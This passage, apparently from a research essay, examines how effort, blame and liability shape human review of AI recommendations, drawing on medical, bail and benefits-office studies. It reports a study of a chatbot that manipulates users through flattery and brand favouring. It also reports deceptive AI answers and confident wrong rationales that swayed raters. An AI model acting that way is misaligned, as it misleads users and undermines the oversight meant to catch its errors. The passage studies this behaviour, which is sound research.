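Forcing helped, but people who had never seen the AI's wrong suggestion still did much better. Forcing reduced overreliance on the complete decision, including the substitute, only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

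Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. Forcing seems to have made people better at catching the AI's errors, but also less willing to follow it in general.

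The benefit also varied between people. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct decisions from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy demanding thought. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex.

### A trial with heart sounds

Making people answer before they saw the AI's recommendation did not help in a medical trial published in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half classified each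 recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

The researchers told every participant that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and none of the last ten. For those last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

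Average accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct only when they rejected the recommendation. Those who had to judge before seeing the recommendation rejected it 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for those who saw it first.

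The gap between the groups changed significantly across the blocks, but the estimate for the last block, 12.5 points against forcing, is imprecise. Its 95 percent interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2 points in favor of forcing to 27 points against it. The trial therefore gives little support for a large benefit in that block, but it doesn't show whether forcing had no effect or did harm.

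The forcing group's first answers were about equally accurate in every block. Participants did the checking and often reached the right answer, but changed it when the AI disagreed. The effort of correcting can't explain this, because keeping their first answer took no more effort than changing it.

What the researchers had told participants about the AI's accuracy may explain this. Suppose a physician is right 75 percent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 percent of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. The physician should then expect the AI alone to be right in 0.96 × 0.25 = 24 percent of cases, and to be right alone in 0.04 × 0.75 = 3 percent. A physician who believed the stated accuracy should therefore defer to the AI in about 89 percent of disagreements. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. Forcing people to form an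 opinion has limited value if they have good reason to think the AI's opinion is better.

The trial has other limitations. The AI's performance always declined in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later blocks, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Participants had no access to the patient or other clinical information. Real malfunctions may be subtler than an AI that starts giving wrong answers every time.

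Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied 150 people using a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for instance by flattering them or favoring a brand. Without protection, participants followed 71.7 percent of its manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 percent. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0 percent, which didn't differ significantly from either other rate.

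The warning makes checking easier because it tells people where to look, while the written response adds work. With about 30 people in each of five groups, the experiment is too small to show that writing did harm, but there was no sign that writing helped. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 participants in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

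### Written reasons for overriding drug alerts

Some clinical software prompts users for a reason when they disagree with it. For example, when a doctor prescribes a drug, the software warns that it may interact with another, and the doctor can override the warning. Many of these systems use fixed rules rather than AI, but prompting for a reason should add to the effort of disagreeing with an AI system in the same way.

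People often override alerts without giving a real explanation. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overrides in two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7 percent of them and chose "physician approved override" from a menu for another 43.3 percent. They typed an explanation in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

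In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts and typed a reason for 0.6 percent of the overrides. The most common reason was a promise to monitor the patient, which was also among the common reasons in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies.

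Stock reasons also reveal little about whether an override was justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides in primary care, and reviewers judged 158 (32 percent) inappropriate because the drug combination could harm the patient or work less well. The most common reason was again that the provider would monitor the patient. Providers chose "other" for 98 overrides but explained only 18 of them.

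Doctors can fill in a reason field in seconds with a menu choice or a few random letters, so it isn't surprising that they still often override alerts. Accepting an alert may also take more work than overriding it, since the doctor has to cancel the prescription and find an alternative. A benefits caseworker who approves an AI draft has nothing more to do, so requiring a justification for disagreement could deter caseworkers much more than doctors.

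None of these records shows the effect of requiring a reason, because they don't include similar alerts that could be overridden without one. A hospital could measure the effect by requiring a reason on a random half of its alerts and having experts judge the overrides in both halves. That would show whether the requirement prevents bad overrides, good ones or neither.

### Running the experiment in an office

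A benefits office could test both costs at once by dividing its caseworkers randomly into four groups:

| | Long correction form | Short correction form |
|---|---|---|
| **No link to the source** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Link to the source** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The effect of checking effort can be measured by comparing the groups with and without links, and that of correction effort by comparing the two forms. The design also shows whether the two interact, as in the search model, where slow repairs discourage checking.

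All four groups should review the same drafts, with the same seeded errors. They should also have the same deadlines, information about the AI's accuracy and supervision. Otherwise, a group might catch more errors because it trusts the AI less or expects a manager to read its work. Most of the drafts should be correct, as in ordinary work, so that the office can also count how many good drafts each group spoils.

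The experiment needs enough wrong drafts to measure a catch rate, and enough caseworkers that a few unusually careful people don't decide the result. The table assumes that the catch rate is 50 percent without links, and that the office wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. It also assumes that each caseworker sees ten wrong drafts and that the correlation between one person's results on any two of them is 0.2.

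| Catch rate with links | Wrong drafts per condition if results were unrelated | Wrong drafts per condition with the correlation | Caseworkers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,562 | 4,374 | 438 |
| 60% | 385 | 1,077 | 108 |
| 70% | 91 | 253 | 26 |

The correlation multiplies the required number of drafts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. This multiplier varies between tasks, and Beck and colleagues estimated it at 1.25 for their task. In the four-group design, each condition in the table combines two groups, so detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent would take 216 caseworkers in total. Testing whether the link works better with the short form would take more caseworkers.

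A smaller office could have each caseworker work both with and without links, in random order, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with their two rates of pay. This keeps most differences between people from affecting the comparison. But habits may carry over, since someone who has learned from the links where errors occur may keep looking there after the links are removed.

### Turning a catch rate into a price

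To convert the result into money, the office also needs to vary a payment. It could offer some randomly chosen caseworkers a bonus for each error they correct and find the bonus that has the same effect as the link. The results might be:

| Link to the source | Bonus per corrected error | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 50% |
| No | $2 | 58% |
| No | $4 | 65% |
| Yes | None | 65% |

The link has the same effect as a $4 bonus, but that doesn't make it worth $4 a draft. Caseworkers have to check every draft, whereas they can earn the bonus only on drafts that are wrong. If 10 percent are wrong, a check that always finds the error earns an extra 40 cents on average:

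price of the checking effort saved per draft = error rate × equivalent bonus

At $24 an hour, 40 cents is one minute's pay. The formula treats a check as all or nothing and assumes that caseworkers know the error rate. If they think errors are rarer than they are, they will value the bonus less and the formula will overstate the price.

Correction cost needs a different calculation because it applies only when a caseworker has decided that a draft is probably wrong. Suppose the short form also has the same effect as a $4 bonus for correcting an error. The work it saves is worth $4 to a caseworker who is certain the draft is wrong. A caseworker who thinks the chance of an error is 50 percent would expect only $2 on average from the bonus, so the work saved is worth $2. A bonus for corrections also encourages people to find errors that aren't there, so the office should watch for a rise in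 changes to correct drafts.

Study 4 of the maze experiments varied both pay and explanations, so it allows a rough estimate of what an explanation is worth in money. Raising the reward from 1 cent to 50 cents made a perfect check worth up to 9.8 cents more per maze, because the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time. The highlighted path reduced overreliance about 2.7 times as much as the higher reward did (2.47 ÷ 0.93). If the effect of money grew in proportion to the amount, the path would be worth about 26 cents per maze, or 1.3 minutes at the study's basic rate of pay.

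That is a plausible amount of time to save on a large maze, but the estimate depends on rewards well above any that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested. The path also helped people find the right exit, so part of the 26 cents reflects better answers rather than less effort. An office can avoid the first problem by testing bonuses large enough to match the full effect of the link. It can reduce the second by testing the link on errors that caseworkers nearly always find when they look.

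## Blame, liability and reputation as part of the cost

A link to the source or a shorter form makes disagreeing quicker, but it doesn't reduce a caseworker's fear of changing a draft and turning out to be wrong. That fear depends on who learns of the decision and how they judge it, so it can differ between two offices that use the same software and forms.

### A penalty for being wrong against the advice

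*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, models a person who receives a recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. The main example is a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them. In a benefits office, the safe action might be to hold a claim until more documents arrive, and the risky one to pay it now.

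Two mistakes are possible. Holding a valid claim causes a loss of c₁, and paying an invalid one causes a loss of c₂. The caseworker also suffers a penalty, Δ₁ or Δ₂, if the mistake went against the AI's recommendation. With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and both penalties at 1, the caseworker's losses are:

| Claim | Decision | AI recommended holding | AI recommended paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Hold | c₁ = 1 | c₁ + Δ₁ = 2 |
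| Valid | Pay | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid | Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid | Pay | c₂ + Δ₂ = 4 | c₂ = 3 |

The office loses only c₁ or c₂, whatever the AI recommended. Without penalties, the caseworker should therefore hold a claim when the probability that it is invalid exceeds c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂), or 25 percent. The penalties move this threshold in opposite directions:

- After a recommendation to hold, it is c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) = 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent.
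- After a recommendation to pay, it is (c₁ + Δ₁) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) = 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent.

These are the caseworker's probabilities after taking the recommendation into account, so the shift is in addition to anything the caseworker learned from it. Suppose the caseworker thinks a claim is 30 percent likely to be invalid. Paying it loses 0.9 on average and holding it loses 0.7, so the office would want the caseworker to hold it. But if the AI recommended paying, holding would lose the caseworker 1.4 on average, so the caseworker pays.

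As the penalties grow, people follow the AI more often, until they depart from it only when certain. This wastes what they know and the AI doesn't, such as something an applicant said in an interview. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never reduce the institution's loss if it weighs the two mistakes as its staff do. If staff weigh them differently, the penalties might help by moving staff towards the action the institution prefers.

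Such penalties could come from institutions, which may examine a bad result more closely when someone ignored advice that would have prevented it. Institutions are likely to be harsher about risky choices than safe ones, because nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. The penalties could also come from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point and count losses from it λ times as heavily as gains, they behave as if Δ₁ were (λ − 1)c₁ and Δ₂ were (λ − 1)c₂. With λ at 2, the penalties in the example would be 1 and 3, even if nobody else learned of the override.

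### Withholding some recommendations

If people are reluctant to overrule a recommendation, one remedy is to give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess also propose that the algorithm sometimes make no recommendation. Doing so in borderline cases loses little information, because its predictions are uncertain there anyway, and people can't be blamed for ignoring advice they never received.

Their simplest example shows how much this can help. The AI and the caseworker each have one clue, a random number between 0 and 1, and a claim is invalid if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The AI recommends paying if its own number is below one half and holding if it is above. In another version, it recommends paying in the lowest third, recommends holding in the highest third and stays silent in between. With error costs of 1 and 3, the office's average loss per claim works out as:

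| Penalty for a mistake against the AI | No recommendations | A recommendation on every claim | Silence in the middle third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.131 |
| Very large | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.264 |

With no penalty, the third option helps only because three messages carry more information than two. When the penalty is very large, an AI that makes a recommendation on every claim is worse than no AI, but staying silent in the middle third makes it useful again. If the dividing line were moved so that the AI recommended paying only when its number was below a quarter, the 0.500 would fall to 0.375, which is no better than giving no recommendations.

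Hiding a full risk score from staff can also improve their decisions, even though it only removes information. A caseworker may read a score just above the usual cut-off as advice to hold, and then fear going against it. If the caseworker faced no penalty for disagreeing, hiding the score could only make decisions worse.

The remedy depends on how caseworkers interpret silence. If they come to think the AI makes no recommendation when something is wrong, they will treat silence as a recommendation to hold, with its own penalty for going against it. McLaughlin and Spiess derive these results mathematically and don't test them on people.

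### Recommendations without new predictions

A recommendation usually comes with a prediction, so it is hard to tell whether people follow the recommendation because they believe the prediction or because following it protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky's bail system to separate these two reasons.

After an arrest, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. During the period Albright studied, a checklist gave each case a risk score from 0 to 24. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but didn't give the score. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low- and moderate-risk cases, and made no recommendation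 for high-risk cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk". The scoring didn't change. The recommendation applied to about 90 percent of cases, whereas judges had previously set lenient bail in 32 percent.

Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using two designs. The first, differences-in-differences, compares the change over time in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent.

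The second design uses only cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A case with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 only the 13-point case came with a recommendation. But the two had different risk labels even before then, and people just above the boundary were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Albright therefore measured the jump in leniency at the boundary before and after the law and took the difference, a method called differences-in-discontinuities.

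| Boundary | Jump in lenient decisions before the law | Jump after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges were lenient in only 16 percent of cases with 14 points, so the difference of 6.2 percentage points at the first boundary is an increase of about 40 percent. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the increase might come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time.

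Albright used the second boundary to put an upper limit on this effect. Low- and moderate-risk cases got the same recommendation, so the risk label is the natural explanation for a jump between them. The jump before the law was 80 percent of the jump afterwards, which suggests that judges already used the labels in about 80 percent of cases. At the moderate-high boundary, the label's full effect can therefore be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8 = 8.1 points. If judges began using the label in the remaining fifth of cases, it accounts for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation alone therefore raised leniency by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40 percent. The calculation assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both boundaries, and that judges who had ignored the labels would have reacted to them like the others. The pre-law estimates are also less precise because they use less than three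 months of data.

As a check, Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanors who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges hardly need a label to see that these people are low risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright interprets these results as evidence that recommendations change judges' liability. If recommendations affected judges only through the predictions behind them, judges who already had those predictions should not have changed their decisions. But a judge who releases someone without money bail risks public anger if that person commits a crime, and a recommendation from the state lets the judge share the blame. In the example with error costs of 1 and 3, reducing the cost of a risky mistake from 3 to 2 would raise the threshold for the safe choice from 25 to 33 percent. Protecting judges who agree with a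 recommendation therefore has a similar effect on their choice to penalizing those who disagree.

Other explanations are possible. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier not to give a reason. The recommendation may also have taught them that "moderate" risk was lower than they had thought, though this can't explain much of the change in the obviously low-risk cases. Because the court records don't show what judges feared when they made their decisions, Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability.

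The evidence from immigration detention is harder to interpret. According to Albright, a 2024 study by David Hausman found that release rates fell by 50 percent after US Immigration and Customs Enforcement stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so officers could have been reacting to either change.

### Whom mock jurors blame

Reviewers have reason to fear blame only if other people really do judge them more harshly for going against an AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with more than 1,300 members of the public, who considered two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives the results for a stroke patient whose radiologist missed bleeding in the brain:

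| What participants learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the case didn't mention AI | Just over 56% |
| It missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| It missed the bleeding too, and its all-clear results are wrong at a stated rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but the AI's finding changed how many people blamed the radiologist. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and says learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

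The same team reported a follow-up in *Nature Health* in 2026, and the figures here come from a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged bleeding on the scan but the radiologist had found none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with it. After the single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75 percent) said the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) after the double reading. These counts give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percentage points for the difference.

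A second reading takes more of the radiologist's time but reduces accountability cost. It may not make the diagnosis more accurate. In the heart-sound trial described earlier, people who had to give their own answer first were no better at resisting a faulty AI. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading for legal protection without catching more errors.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." McLaughlin and Spiess's model includes almost exactly this penalty. Baird argues that the incentive harms patients through unnecessary tests and anxiety.

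Both experiments cover only cases where the AI raises an alarm, the physician dismisses it and the AI is right. They don't show how people judge a physician who orders a test that the AI considered unnecessary, or a caseworker who replaces one rent figure with another. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the problem too. Participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

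Two experiments tested how people judge physicians who accept or reject an AI's treatment advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), US adults read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a much higher, nonstandard one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

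Both teams found that participants judged physicians more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. That comparison mixes two things, because a physician who rejects standard advice departs from normal practice as well as from the AI. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose, with and without the AI's support, isolates the second. The published averages imply these drops in rating for going against the AI:

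| Participants | Physician gave the standard dose | Physician gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

The drops of 0.07 and 0.24 could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. In the United States, going against the AI lowered the rating by the same amount whichever dose the physician gave. The drop was about a third as large in 2023 as in 2020. This may not mean people have become more forgiving, because the samples came from different survey panels and the second team excluded nearly half of its US participants, partly for failing attention checks.

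Tacconelli and colleagues found that when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. A physician who rejects such advice goes against the AI but returns to normal practice, and the two effects roughly cancel. A caseworker probably has the most to fear from overriding an AI draft that also follows the office's usual rules.

All four medical experiments start with a patient who has already been harmed. The blame a reviewer should expect also depends on how likely harm is and how often harm leads to a complaint. Reviewers may expect more or less blame than jurors would give them.

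### When following the AI looks bad

Concern about how others see them can also push reviewers to disagree, since a worker who accepts every recommendation may look lazy or unnecessary. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people avoid an AI's advice for this reason even when others' opinions of them don't affect their pay.

Almog recruited 220 US residents online to classify 50 blurred images, choosing from 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After answering, participants saw the AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. Everyone received $7, plus a $5 bonus if their final answer was right in one randomly chosen round. They all had to join a short video call to learn whether they had won the bonus. Half of them knew in advance that the researcher on the call would review how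 often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

| | Ordinary call | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| Final answer right | 80.9% | 78.2% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The review didn't significantly change the accuracy of first answers or the time people spent deciding whether to switch. Almog estimates that the answers people kept because of the review were right only about 25 percent of the time. More people in the review group also felt uncomfortable about the decision, 42 compared with 27 in the other group.

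White participants showed no response to the review, and the effect came mainly from participants of other ethnicities. This comparison was exploratory and used a small sample, so it needs repeating. Although Almog described the review in neutral language, some participants may have taken it as a hint that they shouldn't rely on the AI.

The observers in the two studies saw different things, which may explain why the results appear to point in opposite directions. The mock jurors saw a single decision that had ended in disaster and an AI that had been right. Almog's participants expected someone to see how often they had relied on the AI, in a task where nobody had come to harm. The same caseworker could feel both pressures, overriding harmless drafts to look independent and approving doubtful ones when a mistake could end in an appeal.

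### Separating accountability cost from effort

Almog's design suggests how to measure accountability cost on its own: keep the work the same and change who sees the decision. A benefits office could give all its caseworkers the same drafts, with the same seeded errors, correction form and box for a justification. It would then assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | What the supervisor sees |
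|---|---|
| Private | No decisions with names attached |
| Overrides visible | Every override, with the caseworker's name |
| Sample visible | The same number of decisions, chosen at random from approvals and overrides, with names |

If the second group corrects fewer errors than the first, the form can't be the cause, because both groups use the same one. The third group shows whether the cause is supervision in general or the attention that overriding attracts. As in the experiment on links and forms, the office should also count changes to correct drafts. Detecting an effect as small as the 6.9-point drop in Almog's experiment would take about 230 caseworkers per group, under the assumptions used earlier for a catch rate of 50 percent.

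People may work harder when someone is watching, in which case the result would again partly reflect effort. Almog checked for this by recording how long participants took. An office could do the same or, for some of the drafts, tell caseworkers where the error is.

The same idea can put a price on reluctance to be seen disagreeing. In the earlier pricing example, a caseworker wanted $2.31 to take the long correction route, and the extra time accounted for all but 71 cents. To find out how much of the 71 cents comes from that reluctance, the experimenter could offer two versions of the long route with identical steps. In one, the justification goes to the supervisor under the caseworker's name, and in the other, the software stores it without a name. If the caseworker is indifferent between $4.00 for the first and $3.55 for the second, being seen costs them 45 cents a letter, and tedium may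 explain the other 26. The supervisor must not learn which version anyone chose, because choosing anonymity could look bad.

An office may also want to know whether staff fear every override or only mistaken ones. McLaughlin and Spiess consider both and point out that a flat cost for any deviation can make people follow advice they know is wrong, while a penalty only for mistaken overrides never does this. When staff are unsure whether a draft is wrong, the two can look the same. With the earlier values of 100 minutes for passing a wrong draft and 20 for replacing a right one, and a correction that takes 8 minutes, the decision threshold is 23 percent. A 30-minute penalty for mistaken overrides raises it to 39 percent, and a flat cost of 18 minutes for appearing on a list of exceptions raises it to 38 percent.

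Small errors that the caseworker knows about can distinguish the two fears. Suppose letting such an error through would lose the caseworker 20 minutes, while correcting it takes 8. Someone who fears only mistakes will correct it, because doing so saves time and carries no risk of being wrong. Someone who fears the list will leave it, because the 8 minutes of work plus 18 for appearing on the list comes to 26. The office could reassure staff who fear making honest mistakes, but it would have to change the list to help those who fear appearing on it.

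Hiding overrides from the supervisor removes only the part of the cost that comes from other people. The loss-aversion version of the model predicts that a caseworker who would privately regret ignoring the AI will still hesitate to override it in the private group. To measure this reluctance, the office could show everyone the same AI estimate of the chance that a claim is invalid, and add the words "recommended: hold" for a random half of the caseworkers in the private group. The label doesn't add work or let anyone else see the decision. If the caseworkers also know the cut-off behind the label, they learn nothing new about the claim from it, so any effect it has should come from their own reluctance to go against a recommendation.

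## Which AI errors get past human review

Reviewers who weigh effort and blame will tend to catch the errors that are quick to find and easy to prove. The errors they miss are therefore likely to be harder to find or prove, so review changes the mix of errors as well as their number.

Suppose the benefits office's drafts contain three types of error, each in 2 percent of drafts. Swapped digits take 1 minute on average to find, and a misread rent takes 5. A missing source of income takes 20, because the caseworker has to read through the bank statements. The caseworker searches for each type separately. Any error the caseworker misses takes up 600 minutes later, and any error found takes 10 minutes to repair. In the search model described earlier, the caseworker keeps looking for an error until the chance that it is still there falls to the average time needed to find it divided by the 590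 minutes saved by catching it.

| Error type | Average time to find | Time spent checking | Drafts with the error before review | After review | Catch rate | Share of escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped digits | 1 min | 2.5 min | 2% | 0.17% | 92% | 6% |
| Misread rent | 5 min | 4.3 min | 2% | 0.85% | 58% | 28% |
| Missing income | 20 min | none | 2% | 2% | 0% | 66% |

Human review halves the errors, from six per hundred drafts to three. Missing incomes make up a third of the AI's errors but two thirds of those that remain after review. Checking for them would save time overall only if they affected more than 3.4 percent of drafts, or if each one that got past review wasted more than 1,010 minutes.

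The example assumes that the caseworker knows the error rates, bears all of the later damage, and finds errors at a constant rate while looking. Its least realistic assumption is that looking for one type of error never turns up another. If a single reading could reveal all three types, the best reading time would be about 7 minutes. Fewer than two errors per hundred drafts would get past review, but missing incomes would make up 74 percent of them. Review changes the mix of errors much less when reviewers have little at stake. If the caseworker lost only 100 minutes to each missed error, they would look only for swapped digits, and missing incomes would be 39 percent of the errors that got past review.

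### Fewer corrections at the same overall accuracy

An AI's help can also change which errors people catch. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The raters judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Three people rated each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

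Some raters worked alone. Others chose from up to three candidate answers written by Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. A third group worked through sub-questions from Gemini, many of them already answered. Shi and colleagues then compared the human answers with the answers the two models gave on their own.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Alone | With Gemini's sub-questions |
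|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy, items the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Human accuracy, items the model got right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Risk | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |

*Opportunity* is the share of all items on which people are right and the model is wrong, so choosing the human answer would correct an error. *Risk* is the share on which people are wrong and the model is right, so choosing the human answer would introduce one. The opportunity and risk figures with help, and the accuracy figures for items the model got right, follow from the other published percentages. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of items. Adding the opportunity of 12.7 percent, someone who always knew whether to use Sonnet's answer or the human one would be right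 on 78 percent.

Overall accuracy hides the fact that people correct far fewer of the model's errors, because gains on other items nearly offset the loss. With Sonnet's candidates, accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the 34.7 percent of items that Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. The first change lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points and the second raised it by 4.8, for a net drop of 0.8 points. In the robot tasks, raters recognized 89.7 percent of one set of unsafe plans when working alone, but 81.2 and 84.9 percent with help.

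Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't establish that raters were randomly assigned to them. Lower ability among the helped raters wouldn't explain the results, because they did better on the items the model got right. But if they were more inclined to defer or more hurried, that could explain both changes. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the study can't show which kind is worse. The advice raters saw didn't always match the model's own answer. On two of the eight datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping.

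The raters working alone weren't reviewing anything, so the fall shows how an AI's contribution affects independent judgment rather than how harder review affects people. Still, it suggests that a reviewer's unaided skill poorly predicts which errors they will catch.

### What surviving errors have in common

The worked example isolates the time it takes to find an error, but lack of knowledge can matter just as much. In the emissions experiment, reviewers missed most of the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules to detect. A reviewer who lacks the necessary knowledge effectively cannot find the error, however long they search.

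Even when checking takes a single click, an error can also survive if it looks so plausible that nobody thinks to check. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians, most of them medical students, to tag the medical concepts in patients' notes. They selected each relevant stretch of text, called a span, and gave it a label from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. In the second half of the study, most of them started from notes that software had partly tagged. When the span was right but the label was wrong, the median clinician accepted 17 percent of the suggestions unchanged. One group also saw wrong spans and kept 33 percent of them on average.

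The software was much simpler than current AI systems, but the study recorded individual mistakes. For a patient with a persistent cough, the software suggested the term "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Ten clinicians accepted it, although they could have seen the definition with one click.

Errors that take more work to correct should also survive more often. The best evidence comes from the emissions experiment, in which reviewers who had to type in the right value made fewer corrections. Levy and colleagues' results fit less well. Wrong spans survived more often than wrong labels, even though clinicians could discard a span with one click but might have to search the vocabulary to replace a label. The two percentages come from different groups and one is a median, so the gap may not be exact. But clinicians may also have left unnecessary tags, such as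 one on the word "sister", because they seemed harmless, even though they were easy to remove.

### Confident errors

Shi and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The AI picked "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male, and then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three people who judged the exchange without seeing Sonnet's candidate answers recognized it as deceptive. Those answers included a firm explanation of why the exchange was honest, and mentioned the opposite view only as something one could argue. Two of the three people who saw them chose the wrong answer.

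In another case, all three raters who had help accepted Sonnet's wrong answer, apparently despite doubts, since they were less confident on average than the three people who had judged alone and got it right. Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate large effects, so the cases don't show how often this happens. But people rarely picked the right answer even when they were shown it. When Sonnet's favorite candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11 percent of those who picked a candidate in the deception task picked the right one. In a task about which of two replies a user would prefer, 16 percent did. Raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet favored, so that candidate's wording, or something about the items themselves, must have drawn them to it.

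Telling reviewers when an AI is unsure may not help them catch its errors either. Levy and colleagues showed one group of clinicians whether each label the AI suggested was high or low confidence. The high-confidence labels were right 90 percent of the time and the low-confidence ones 70 percent, but the confidence marks made no noticeable difference to how often clinicians changed wrong labels. The group had only five people, and some said they had paid little attention to the marks.

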